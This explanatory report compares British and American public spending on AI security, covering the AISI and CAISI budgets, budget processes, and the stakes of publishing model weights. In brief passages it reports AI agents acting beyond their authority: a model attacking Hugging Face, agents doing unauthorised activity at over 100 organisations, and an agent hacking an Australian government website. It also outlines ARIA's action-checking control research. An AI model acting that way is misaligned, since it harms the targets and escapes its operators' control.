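# Government spending on AI security in the United States and United Kingdom

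## The institutes, the budgets and the weights: what a reader needs first

The British and American governments each run a small office that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, mainly by testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research budget plans, DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025-26 and £60 million for each of the four years after it. The American office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Britain spends far more than the United States on examining these models, although the United States has major AI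 developers and Britain has none of its own.

How much more the UK spends than the US depends on what is counted. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put US funding at about one-eighth of the UK's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. A loan probably explains the difference. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated CAISI's yearly resources at about $15 million, which included a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

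### The two offices

AISI is a directorate of DSIT, so it is part of a ministry, not an independent regulator. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff, according to the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations concern misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others concern loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. In summer 2026 OpenAI disclosed such a case, in which one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides AI tools.

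CAISI sits a level further down, as a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, which is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its official page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That name dates from autumn 2026, after Congress had settled the budgets on record so far. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed what the center tests: general ability in software, reasoning and mathematics; dangerous ability in cyber, chemical and biological fields; Chinese frontier models; and how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions on a user's behalf.

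Neither office has the legal power to make a company submit a model. In Britain, AISI has no statutory power and developers deal with it voluntarily, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. In the United States, CAISI works through agreements such as those NIST announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An agreement can give testers access to a model before and after release, and can waive terms of service that would otherwise forbid them to attack its safeguards. President Trump's June 2026 order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, kept participation voluntary. Developers may opt in to a government review of up to 30 days, and agencies may not turn the scheme into mandatory licensing, according to TechTarget's *Trump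 AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A voluntary testing arrangement can lapse without anyone breaking a law. In September 2026, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete, and AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The following month, AI Minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed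 about the permanence of any outcome".

Governments' compulsory powers over AI companies lie outside the institutes. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and according to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved.

### Three kinds of spending under one name

"AI security spending" can mean studying and testing advanced models, which is what AISI and CAISI do. HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for AISI in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

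It can also mean protecting AI systems from attack, especially the files that contain a trained model. Spending on this is hard to isolate because it tends to sit inside larger budget lines. A loose example is the $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The bureau tries to keep advanced technology from foreign adversaries, and AI is only part of that work. NIST's planned standards for high-security AI data centres are a much closer example, but NIST's presentation did not give their cost.

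AI security can also mean defending society against attacks made with AI. The same Treasury package included three sums for this, none of which pays for testing frontier models: £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in the country's cyber defences; £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure; and £165 million for biosecurity.

Totals vary widely depending on which of these a writer includes. The October announcement comes to £120 million for testing alone and £415 million with the cyber and biosecurity items. The head of techUK, a trade body, put it at more than £600 million, which includes investment in AI firms, adoption and jobs. In the United States, the total is $10 million for CAISI alone and more than $420 million with the export-control bureau.

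Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported £154 million in the same Budget for strengthening cyber defences. That figure may already include the Cyber Shield and the infrastructure centre, so adding all three could count the same money twice. *Budget comments* also reported £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. This spending is hard to classify because such incidents need not involve an attacker.

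### How a figure becomes money

News stories about US government spending quote figures from several stages of the budget process. The president sends Congress a budget request, which is a proposal. Congress may pass an authorisation, a law that creates or continues a programme and may set a spending ceiling. Only an appropriation provides the money, for a fiscal year that runs from October to September and is numbered by the year in which it ends. If appropriations have not passed by October, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running largely at the previous year's level and delays planned increases.

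A budget request can differ widely from the bill Congress negotiates, as it did in fiscal 2026. The administration asked for a 57% cut to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that the bill negotiators agreed on in January 2026 gave the foundation $8.8 billion, slightly less than the previous year's $9.1 billion. By then, the fiscal year was three months old and the government was running on a continuing resolution.

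The same distinction applies to CAISI's funding. A House bill to write the center into law would authorise $20 million a year, twice its present funding. But a bill to establish CAISI, in the text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, does so "subject to the availability of appropriations". Passing such an authorisation would give the center a legal basis and a funding target, but the appropriations committees would still decide how much it received. Congress had enacted no budget for fiscal 2027 by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 12 November, six weeks into that fiscal year.

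In Britain, the Spending Review sets departments' budgets several years ahead. The 2025 review gave AISI £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The Chancellor can announce more in the annual Budget, which is where the extra £120 million came from. Parliament approves the money one year at a time by voting on documents called Estimates. The government can revise these during the year, as DSIT did with a Supplementary Estimate for 2025-26. For 2026-27 DSIT sought about £16 billion within its main spending limits, so AISI's £60 million is less than 0.5% of that total.

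The outturn is what the department actually spends, and it appears in the department's accounts after the financial year closes in March. It can differ from the plan because DSIT moves money between years and programmes. DSIT warned that its published allocations were only "a guide" and would not necessarily match the outturn. A Spending Review figure is also a plan, but it is firmer than an American budget request because a British government can normally get its budget through the Commons.

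In an appropriation, "up to" sets a ceiling, so the recipient may get less, while "no less than" sets a floor. The statement that Congress published to explain the fiscal 2026 appropriation uses both. As quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, it gives "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. The $10 million usually quoted for CAISI is therefore the most that the statement allowed. Even informed sources sometimes misstate or omit these qualifiers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) described the $55 million as "up to" that amount, which turns a floor into a ceiling. ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), signed by members of Congress, gives both sums without a qualifier.

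Differences in the periods that budgets cover cause even more confusion. AISI's £240 million covers four years, or £60 million a year. Mint reported the £240 million alongside an annual budget of about £66 million and CAISI's $10 million a year, so a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that AISI has 24 times as much money as CAISI, or that the two British sums add together. The Treasury gave no period for the extra £120 million, although it did for other items in the same release, such as £23 million "over the next three years" for an institute that studies AI's economic effects. The extra money would raise AISI's budget from £60 million a year to £100 million if spread over three years, or to £180 million for a single year if spent all at once.

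### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are close to what the developer wants. A comparatively short program then combines each input with the weights to produce an answer. The file contains nearly everything the model gained from training, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further, which changes what it will and will not do.

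Open weights are weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download. Users can run the model privately, adapt it and study how it works inside, but they can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Protected weights stay on the developer's machines, guarded against theft, and customers can only send the model requests and receive its answers. The developer can then watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten safeguards or shut the model down. Anthropic's blocked model went offline within days of CAISI's apparent test.

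An order of that kind would not work on a published file, because the developer can delete the original from the download site but not the copies on other people's drives. A licence restrains only people who intend to obey it or whom a court can find, and a corrected version helps only if people install it. A House of Commons committee heard evidence to this effect in 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's report, which lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in British protection. Developers cannot recover stolen copies any more than published ones. A developer who keeps weights private can still publish them later, but cannot reverse that decision.

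Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, but this matters only if the model can do serious harm. People on both sides of the dispute over publishing argue about marginal risk, the danger that releasing a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If an equally able model is already free to download, releasing another adds little danger. Marginal risk therefore depends heavily on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

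Estimating marginal risk requires tests, and for open weights these have to come before release because published weights cannot be recalled. Governments pay AISI and CAISI for tests of this kind, so the two offices' budgets affect how much anyone will know when a developer decides whether to publish. The Commons committee wants AISI to supply the technical evidence, ministers to decide what risks the country should accept, and a separate regulator to enforce those decisions. For now, developers judge whether their own systems are safe enough to release.

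The choice about weights also affects what other security spending can achieve. As long as powerful models are not freely available, spending to guard them against thieves and foreign states can help keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. Once people can freely download similarly powerful models, whichever country they come from, guarding the remaining ones achieves much less, and governments must rely more on cyber defence and biosecurity.

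## What the United Kingdom has spent

Britain first set money aside for this work in April 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government promised a new Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million as start-up funding rather than a yearly budget. Ministers wanted the money to help Britain build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses, as well as make them safe. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Ministers promised to maintain its 2024-25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

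The table lists the main sums that ministers planned or announced from then until the Budget of October 2026.

| Announced | Recipient | Sum | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | Start-up funding |
| 2025 | AISI | £66 million | 2025-26 |
| 2025 | AISI | £240 million (£60 million a year) | 2026-27 to 2029-30 |
| 2026 | AISI | £120 million extra | – |
| 2026 | National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | – |
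| 2026 | National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | – |
| 2026 | National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | – |
| 2026 | National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | – |

### A flat budget, slightly cut

In its plan, DSIT described AISI's £60 million a year as enough "to maintain current operations". That is about 9% less in cash than the £66 million for 2025-26. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025-26, a real-terms cut of 16%. The cut might be harmless if the 2025-26 figure included one-off costs such as equipment. Otherwise, AISI would have to do the same work with less money while developers kept releasing new models to test.

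The plan covers nine organisations and programmes, and AISI's budget is the smallest. Only the budgets for AISI and for Britain's contribution to European research programmes are lower in 2029-30 than in 2025-26, and the European figure falls mainly because a temporary guarantee scheme is winding down. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, rises from £184 million a year to £400 million, and DSIT promised to look for opportunities to raise it further. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, gets £558 million over the four years, more than twice AISI's £240 million.

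AISI's money probably counts as capital spending, even though much of it must go on salaries, because DSIT puts research and development in its capital budget. This would explain why AISI has a figure for 2029-30, a year for which the 2025 Spending Review did not set day-to-day budgets.

Parliament votes on spending totals for DSIT as a whole, not on AISI's £66 million separately. During 2025-26, DSIT moved £180 million for European programmes into later years and received an extra £40.5 million to trial AI in public services. A £6 million cut to AISI is very small by comparison, and a later government could easily reverse it.

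On his first day as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished the department that drew up these plans and moved most of its work into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* AISI moved instead to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's later spending should therefore appear in the Cabinet Office's accounts. The fact sheet also announced an AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 taskforce, to drive the government's overall AI strategy.

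Reorganising departments also costs money. Setting up a new one costs at least £15 million, a quarter of AISI's planned annual budget, according to an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, cited in Raconteur. Lost working time costs far more. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. AISI's main asset is its technical staff, so losing people could do more damage than the £6 million cut.

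### The October 2026 Budget

HM Treasury announced most of the Budget's AI measures on 24 October 2026, four days before John Healey, Burnham's Chancellor, presented his first Budget. They included an extra £120 million for AISI to spend on testing, research and developing technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put the extra money at $161 million. At that exchange rate, AISI's existing £60 million a year is about $80 million.

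The £120 million has no stated period, so any estimate of AISI's new annual budget depends on an assumption about how many years the money covers. If AISI receives all of it by March 2030, its four-year total rises from £240 million to £360 million, an average of £90 million a year, or 36% more than in 2025-26. If the Treasury spread the money beyond 2030, the yearly increase would be smaller, but it would still exceed the earlier cut as long as the Treasury paid it over less than 20 years.

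Even the £60 million base is uncertain for the later years. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) looks ahead to another spending review, which could replace the figures DSIT published in 2025.

The largest security item in the Budget was £165 million for biosecurity. The money is split between £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million to strengthen disease surveillance and help develop medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, against priority pathogens. This work complements AISI's tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The new lab should help the country notice an outbreak, whether or not anyone used AI to cause it. Much of the £165 million would therefore be worth spending even if AI posed no biological danger, so it is hard to say how much of it counts as spending on AI security.

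The National Cyber Shield received £60 million for its first phase. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, had announced the project in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). The £60 million includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security firms, as well as funding for preliminary work on a regulatory sandbox, where firms can try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

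A further £70 million will set up the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre at the NCSC, to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do. The government has some evidence that this approach works. In a speech on 12 October, AI Minister Kanishka Narayan said that its monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, which covered the speech, also reported that officials using frontier models had found more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which the government had since patched. The government reported these results itself, and they come from its own systems. Power companies and hospitals run older and more varied equipment, and getting hundreds of separate owners to fix flaws may be harder than finding them.

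James Mackay, chief executive of the security training company MetaCompliance, welcomed the money but pointed out to Professional Security that many attacks begin with human error, which better software does not fix. His company has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the Treasury's list of AI security measures contains nothing for training ordinary staff.

The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit will deal with rogue AI agents. Incidents involving them had become fairly common by the Budget. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and that Anthropic had disclosed two cases. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Narayan had already asked AISI, the NCSC and the culture and digital department to work out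 together how the country should contain such agents. The unit's work will be closely related to AISI's, but AISI mostly examines models before release, while the unit will deal with what happens after release.

### Adding up the headlines

Newspapers and trade bodies gave totals for this Budget ranging from £415 million to more than £700 million. The smallest is the figure for security in techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), which comes from four items:

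£165 million + £120 million + £60 million + £70 million = £415 million

The "£600 million" reported in ITPro and elsewhere also includes six non-security items for which HM Treasury gave amounts: £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British firms; £60 million for buying research and development from British firms; £30 million for local partnerships; £23 million for the AI Economics Institute; £18 million for a chip design academy; and £15 million for a prize. These bring the total to £621 million.

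The "£700 million" headline came after the Budget. By then techUK had added £60 million for an AI Pathfinder Fund, which pays for work across government, and raised its procurement figure from £60 million to £80 million, bringing the total to £701 million.

| Headline | Exact total | Security items | AISI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "£415 million" | £415 million | £415 million | 29% |
| "£600 million" | £621 million | £415 million | 19% |
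| "£700 million" | £701 million | £415 million | 17% |

None of the £80 million rise between the last two totals went to the four security items. The government had not found more money for AI safety, though a reader could reasonably have thought so when the headline figure went from £600 million to £700 million.

None of these totals includes the £40 million agentic unit or the £154 million for cyber defences that Professional Security reported. If the unit is separate, adding it brings the security total to £455 million. Adding the £154 million could double count some spending, because it may already include the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, which together cost £130 million. That would leave £24 million for other work, possibly the NCSC's new training centre in Manchester, for which the Treasury gave no figure. If the figures cover the same years, the £154 million cannot also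 include the full cost of the agentic unit, which would bring the three to £170 million.

Most likely, the £154 million includes the shield and the vulnerability centre, and the unit's £40 million is separate. If so, the Budget provided £479 million for security (£415 million + £24 million + £40 million). If the £154 million is entirely new money, the total is £609 million. Its similarity to the "£600 million" headline figure is a coincidence, because the headline figure includes company investment and local partnerships and leaves out the unit and any extra cyber money.

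### What £200 million of credits is worth

The AI Biosecurity Lab will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will deduct the price of using their models from these credits instead of billing the lab.

Some reports treated the credits like cash. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* described the lab as backed by up to £200 million from the companies and £100 million from the government. The summary of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* called the £200 million an investment in the lab, although the article itself explained that the lab would spend the credits on the two companies' own models.

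Credits are worth less than the same sum in cash, partly because the lab cannot use them to pay biologists or buy sequencing machines. The £200 million is also a maximum. More importantly, credits save the lab money only on model use that it would otherwise have bought. Suppose it would have spent £20 million of its £100 million on OpenAI and Anthropic models. The credits would free that £20 million for other purposes, and the remaining £180 million in credits would cover extra use that the lab would not have bought at full price. The extra use could still produce good science, because searching large collections of genetic data takes a lot of computing, but £180 million would overstate its value to the lab. It would probably overstate the cost to the companies too, since they normally charge customers more than it costs to run the models.

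OpenAI and Anthropic also make models that AISI tests, so the gift creates a conflict of interest. The credits go to the lab and don't fund anyone at AISI, but both bodies belong to the same government, and Narayan has spoken publicly for both. If AISI found a serious danger in a donor's new model, ministers would have to decide how hard to press a company that their flagship biosecurity project depended on. The company would not need to make threats, because officials would know that the credits run out and someone would have to ask for more.

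AISI already depended on these companies for voluntary access to their unreleased models, which it needs more than credits. A developer that disliked AISI's findings could withdraw that access. By comparison, the credits add only a little to the companies' influence over testing.

The credits may matter more for legislation. When the Treasury announced them, ministers were preparing amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting serious AI incidents, and both donors had recently had such incidents. A government writing rules for two companies has good reason to be careful about accepting £200 million of services from them. It could reduce the problem by publishing the terms of the gift, including what happens to the credits if a donor objects to a new law. The lab could also keep enough of its cash budget free to buy models from other developers. Google DeepMind is already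 one of its partners, although the Treasury announced no credits from that company.

### Grants and research outside AISI

AISI also funds outside researchers. The government announced AISI's Systemic Safety Grants in May 2024 with £8.5 million. They support research on protecting society from the effects of AI in areas such as health care, finance and the spread of false information. The first round offered £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000. The Challenge Fund followed in 2025 with £5 million, equal to one month of AISI's planned budget. Its grants, also of up to £200,000, are for work on safeguards and on keeping AI systems under control.

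The Alignment Project is larger. It funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026. AISI runs the project, but some of the money comes from outside government, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic is also a backer. This is a more direct conflict of interest than the biosecurity credits, because AISI manages a fund that the companies contribute to. However, the sum is much smaller than the credits, and the grants go to outside researchers rather than to the people who test the companies' models.

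Government money for these three programmes probably comes out of AISI's budget, so adding it to the £66 million or the £60 million a year would count it twice. Contributions from companies and charities are on top of that budget.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has its own budget of £59 million over several years, which is close to a full year of AISI's budget. It is trying to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. In one version of the idea, a separate program would check each action that an AI system proposed, for example in running an electricity grid, and block any action it could not prove safe. The programme funds a single line of research, which may not succeed. It is a small part of ARIA's work. DSIT planned to give the agency £1.22 billion over the four years to 2029-30, without a separate figure for Safeguarded AI.

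The Laboratory for AI Security Research is a partnership between government bodies, universities and companies that studies how AI affects national security. It started in November 2024 with £8.2 million from the government. Much of its work is on how attackers might interfere with AI systems, whereas AISI mostly studies how models could harm people.

The five programmes come to about £108 million, more than half of which is for Safeguarded AI. The total covers several years and includes private money. The programmes support a wider range of research than you would expect from AISI's budget alone, particularly on how to make models safer after a test finds a problem.

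### AISI beside the larger budgets

DSIT planned to spend £58.5 billion on research and development over the four years from April 2026. AISI's £240 million was 0.4% of that. If the whole £120 million arrives within the same period, AISI's total will be equivalent to 0.6%. Most of the £58.5 billion goes to universities, research institutes and businesses in every field of science, so a small share for one institute doesn't by itself show neglect. But DSIT promised that the total would grow faster than inflation, and in the same document it cut AISI's budget and then froze it.

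Government funding for British AI companies is a closer comparison. The 2025 Spending Review provided £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, Civil Service World reported. This included £240 million (12%) for AISI and up to £500 million (25%) for a Sovereign AI Unit to help build national AI champions. The unit's fund opened in April 2026. By June it had made three equity investments and given six companies access to computing power, according to *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*. The October Budget added £60 million to the fund, bringing it to as much as £560 million, compared with £360 million for AISI.

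The gap in real cost is probably smaller than the gap between those figures. When the fund buys shares in a company, the government may later sell them, at a profit or a loss, but it can't recover the money AISI spends on tests. Some of the sovereign AI package may also pay for security. The £80 million for procurement covers AI security and assurance, meaning independent checks that a system is safe and does what its maker claims. techUK complained that the government's plan for a British assurance industry still had no dedicated funding.

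Ministers justify the sovereign AI money partly on security grounds, arguing that Britain cannot rely entirely on technology built overseas. The argument has some merit for AISI, which could test a British company's frontier model without waiting for permission from Washington. But £560 million is unlikely to produce such a model. techUK, which welcomed the money, called it modest by the standards of global AI investment, and the fund is dividing it among many firms, some of them in robotics and manufacturing. For the next few years at least, AISI will mostly be testing American models, and its extra £120 million will be useful only while it has access to them.

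## What the United States has spent

CAISI tests many of the same American models as AISI, with much less money. The table shows CAISI's funding by year, including the $10 million loan. The White House has asked Congress to nearly triple CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2027. By early December, Congress had not passed the increase, and the government was funded by a continuing resolution.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Loan | Total |
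|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | – | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million | Up to about $15 million |
| 2027 | Not enacted (White House requested $27 million) | – | – |

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help civilian agencies update their technology. The even split between 2025 and 2026 is approximate. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a $4.3 million transfer in 2025 "for IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. This was probably the first part of the loan, which would leave $5.7 million for 2026.

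NIST may have to pay back some or all of the money. From February 2024 the fund required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and in May 2025 it began to favour full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. Counting the loan, CAISI had $40 million over the three years. That total falls to $35 million if NIST repays half the loan and to $30 million if it repays everything, in which case the loan only let CAISI spend some of its future money early.

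CAISI probably can't count on a second loan of this size. Congress gave the whole fund $5 million for 2026, half of what CAISI borrowed, and the House and Senate committees both propose $5 million again for 2027.

### CAISI did not get $55 million

For 2026, Congress gave NIST $55 million for all its AI research, of which at most $10 million is for CAISI. The full $55 million is commonly misattributed to CAISI, an easy mistake because the two figures appear together in Congress's explanatory statement.

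The other $45 million or more pays for NIST's wider work on AI, which includes guidelines, benchmarks and technical standards. NIST also wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In April 2026 ARI and 25 other organisations, including universities and software companies, cited the framework's wide adoption when they asked House appropriators for more money for NIST. Work like this can make AI safer, but it is separate from testing whether a new model can help someone build a weapon.

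NIST can't move the $45 million to CAISI on its own. The 2026 law directs agencies to follow the explanatory statement, and agencies need approval from the appropriations committees before cutting a listed programme to pay for something else, as Federal Budget IQ explained.

NIST puts its whole AI programme at $56 million in 2026, up from $51 million in 2025. At the exchange rate reported in October, AISI's £66 million for 2025-26 was about $89 million. AISI therefore had almost six times CAISI's resources but only about 1.6 times NIST's AI budget. The comparison with NIST makes the United States look closer to the United Kingdom than it is, because most of NIST's AI money does not go to CAISI. NIST's whole AI programme has 93 posts, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

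NIST was also slow to spend its AI money. In 2025 it committed $38.2 million of the $51 million, or about three-quarters. It had 81 AI posts that year but 67 full-time-equivalent staff, so vacancies probably explain part of the shortfall. NIST planned to commit $70 million in 2026, about $14 million more than that year's appropriation. Some of the unspent money may have been CAISI's, but NIST's figures cover the whole AI programme. If CAISI has similar trouble filling posts, a bigger appropriation will take time to produce more testing.

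NIST's overall budget is a poor guide to its spending on AI. The budget rose 60%, from $1.157 billion in 2025 to $1.847 billion in 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a March presentation by two of the agency's officials, shows that $663 million of the $690 million increase was earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, often in their own states. Funding for NIST's own laboratories, which includes the AI programme, fell by $13 million. The AI programme grew by $5 million that year because NIST protected it while other laboratory work shrank.

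### The request for 2027

The White House wants to expand CAISI while cutting funding for most of the rest of NIST. Its budget request would reduce NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, a cut of almost 14%. CAISI's expansion is the only programme increase in the NIST request.

NIST has published two figures for CAISI's new budget. Its budget submission adds $16 million to an existing $11 million, for a total of $27 million, the figure the Institute for Progress also uses. In June, a second *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) showed CAISI's budget rising from $11 million to $28 million.

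The extra million is probably an inflation adjustment. NIST's AI budget would rise by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million. Of the increase, $16.05 million is for CAISI's expansion and $0.95 million covers higher pay and prices across the AI programme. The June slides seem to list all $17 million under CAISI. The same adjustment may explain why NIST starts from $11 million when Congress allowed only $10 million, since $10 million plus $0.95 million rounds to $11 million. If so, the slides include the adjustment twice, and $27 million is the better figure.

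About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, covering their abilities, weaknesses and any threat to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. CAISI would gain 34 posts, including AI researchers, engineers and two senior specialists in cyber offence. NIST expects hiring to take time, so it budgets for only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year.

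About $5.1 million of the new money in that year, less than a third, would go to staff pay and benefits. NIST would spend most of the rest on research contracts, outside services, equipment, communications and utilities. The researchers' salaries would range from about $144,000 to $169,000. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at a company, FedScoop reported. He hoped to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty."

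NIST's target is for CAISI to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra $16 million, compared with four without it. By 2029, it would publish 12 reports with the increase and five without. The increase works out at $4 million per additional report in 2027, falling to about $2.3 million by 2029 if the funding stays the same. These figures probably overstate the cost of testing, because CAISI also tests models for developers and other agencies without necessarily publishing the results.

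Cuts elsewhere at NIST could offset some of CAISI's gains. Relative to a 2027 baseline that allows for inflation, the request would cut $52.9 million from basic measurement science, $29.5 million from quantum research, $20.4 million from biotechnology and $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy. Biotechnology would keep all 150 posts but lose 35% of its funding, leaving its scientists much less for equipment and outside research. CAISI tests models for biological and cyber dangers, so the cuts would hurt its work if it relies on those scientists for laboratory work or advice.

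### What Congress has done with it

Neither chamber had settled CAISI's budget for 2027 by early December. The House Appropriations Committee's bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), gives NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the White House requested. But it keeps the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million programme for small manufacturers, which the White House wants to abolish. With that laboratory total, NIST could give CAISI the full increase only by cutting its other research at least as deeply as the White House proposed.

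The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary lists $1.1 billion for NIST, with no separate sum for CAISI. Congress often leaves sums this small out of the bill. CAISI's $10 million for 2026 was in the joint explanatory statement, which negotiators wrote after the House and Senate had agreed on a final version. The final 2027 figure will probably appear in the same kind of document.

The House passed the 2026 bill by 397 to 28 in January, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15. The House committee approved its 2027 bill in May by only 32 to 28, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* in the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy. The Senate committee released its text in November as a draft for a committee vote. The cover still had a blank space for a date in June.

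President Trump signed the current continuing resolution on 2 September, and it runs until 11 December. By 30 November none of the 12 annual spending bills was law. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reported that the House had passed three and the Senate none. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate committee, said he had heard nobody talking about finishing the bills before February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If Congress misses the deadline, agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year.

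On 2 December negotiators were close to a deal on another stopgap, into late March. The main obstacle was a dispute over the war with Iran, unrelated to AI. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits* reported that Democrats wanted limits on the war and that Republicans were considering accepting some in return for money to replace munitions.

A stopgap also leaves out new programmes unless Congress agrees to exceptions, known as anomalies. In November the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of requested exceptions. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, described requests including $5 billion for missile defence, $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme and $70 million for monitoring biological threats and infectious diseases, but none for CAISI. Without an exception, CAISI would have to wait for a full-year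 bill to get its increase.

The delay matters even if Congress eventually approves the full $27 million. At the 2026 rate, CAISI would have received about $5 million by the end of March, halfway through the fiscal year. It would then have $22 million to spend in the remaining six months, more than twice its usual appropriation for a full year. NIST can carry research money into the next year, as it did with $81 million across its research account at the end of 2025, so CAISI might not lose unspent money. But it would be hard to recruit 34 people before Congress approved the money.

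The next Congress may make the choice. The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) pointed out that a stopgap to 31 March would let the incoming Democratic majorities revisit the 2027 spending levels. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have backed a much larger budget for CAISI, although her committee doesn't control appropriations. Short of a cut, the worst outcome for CAISI would be a stopgap for the whole year. Congress funded the government that way in 2025, and CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million.

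### Bills that promise more

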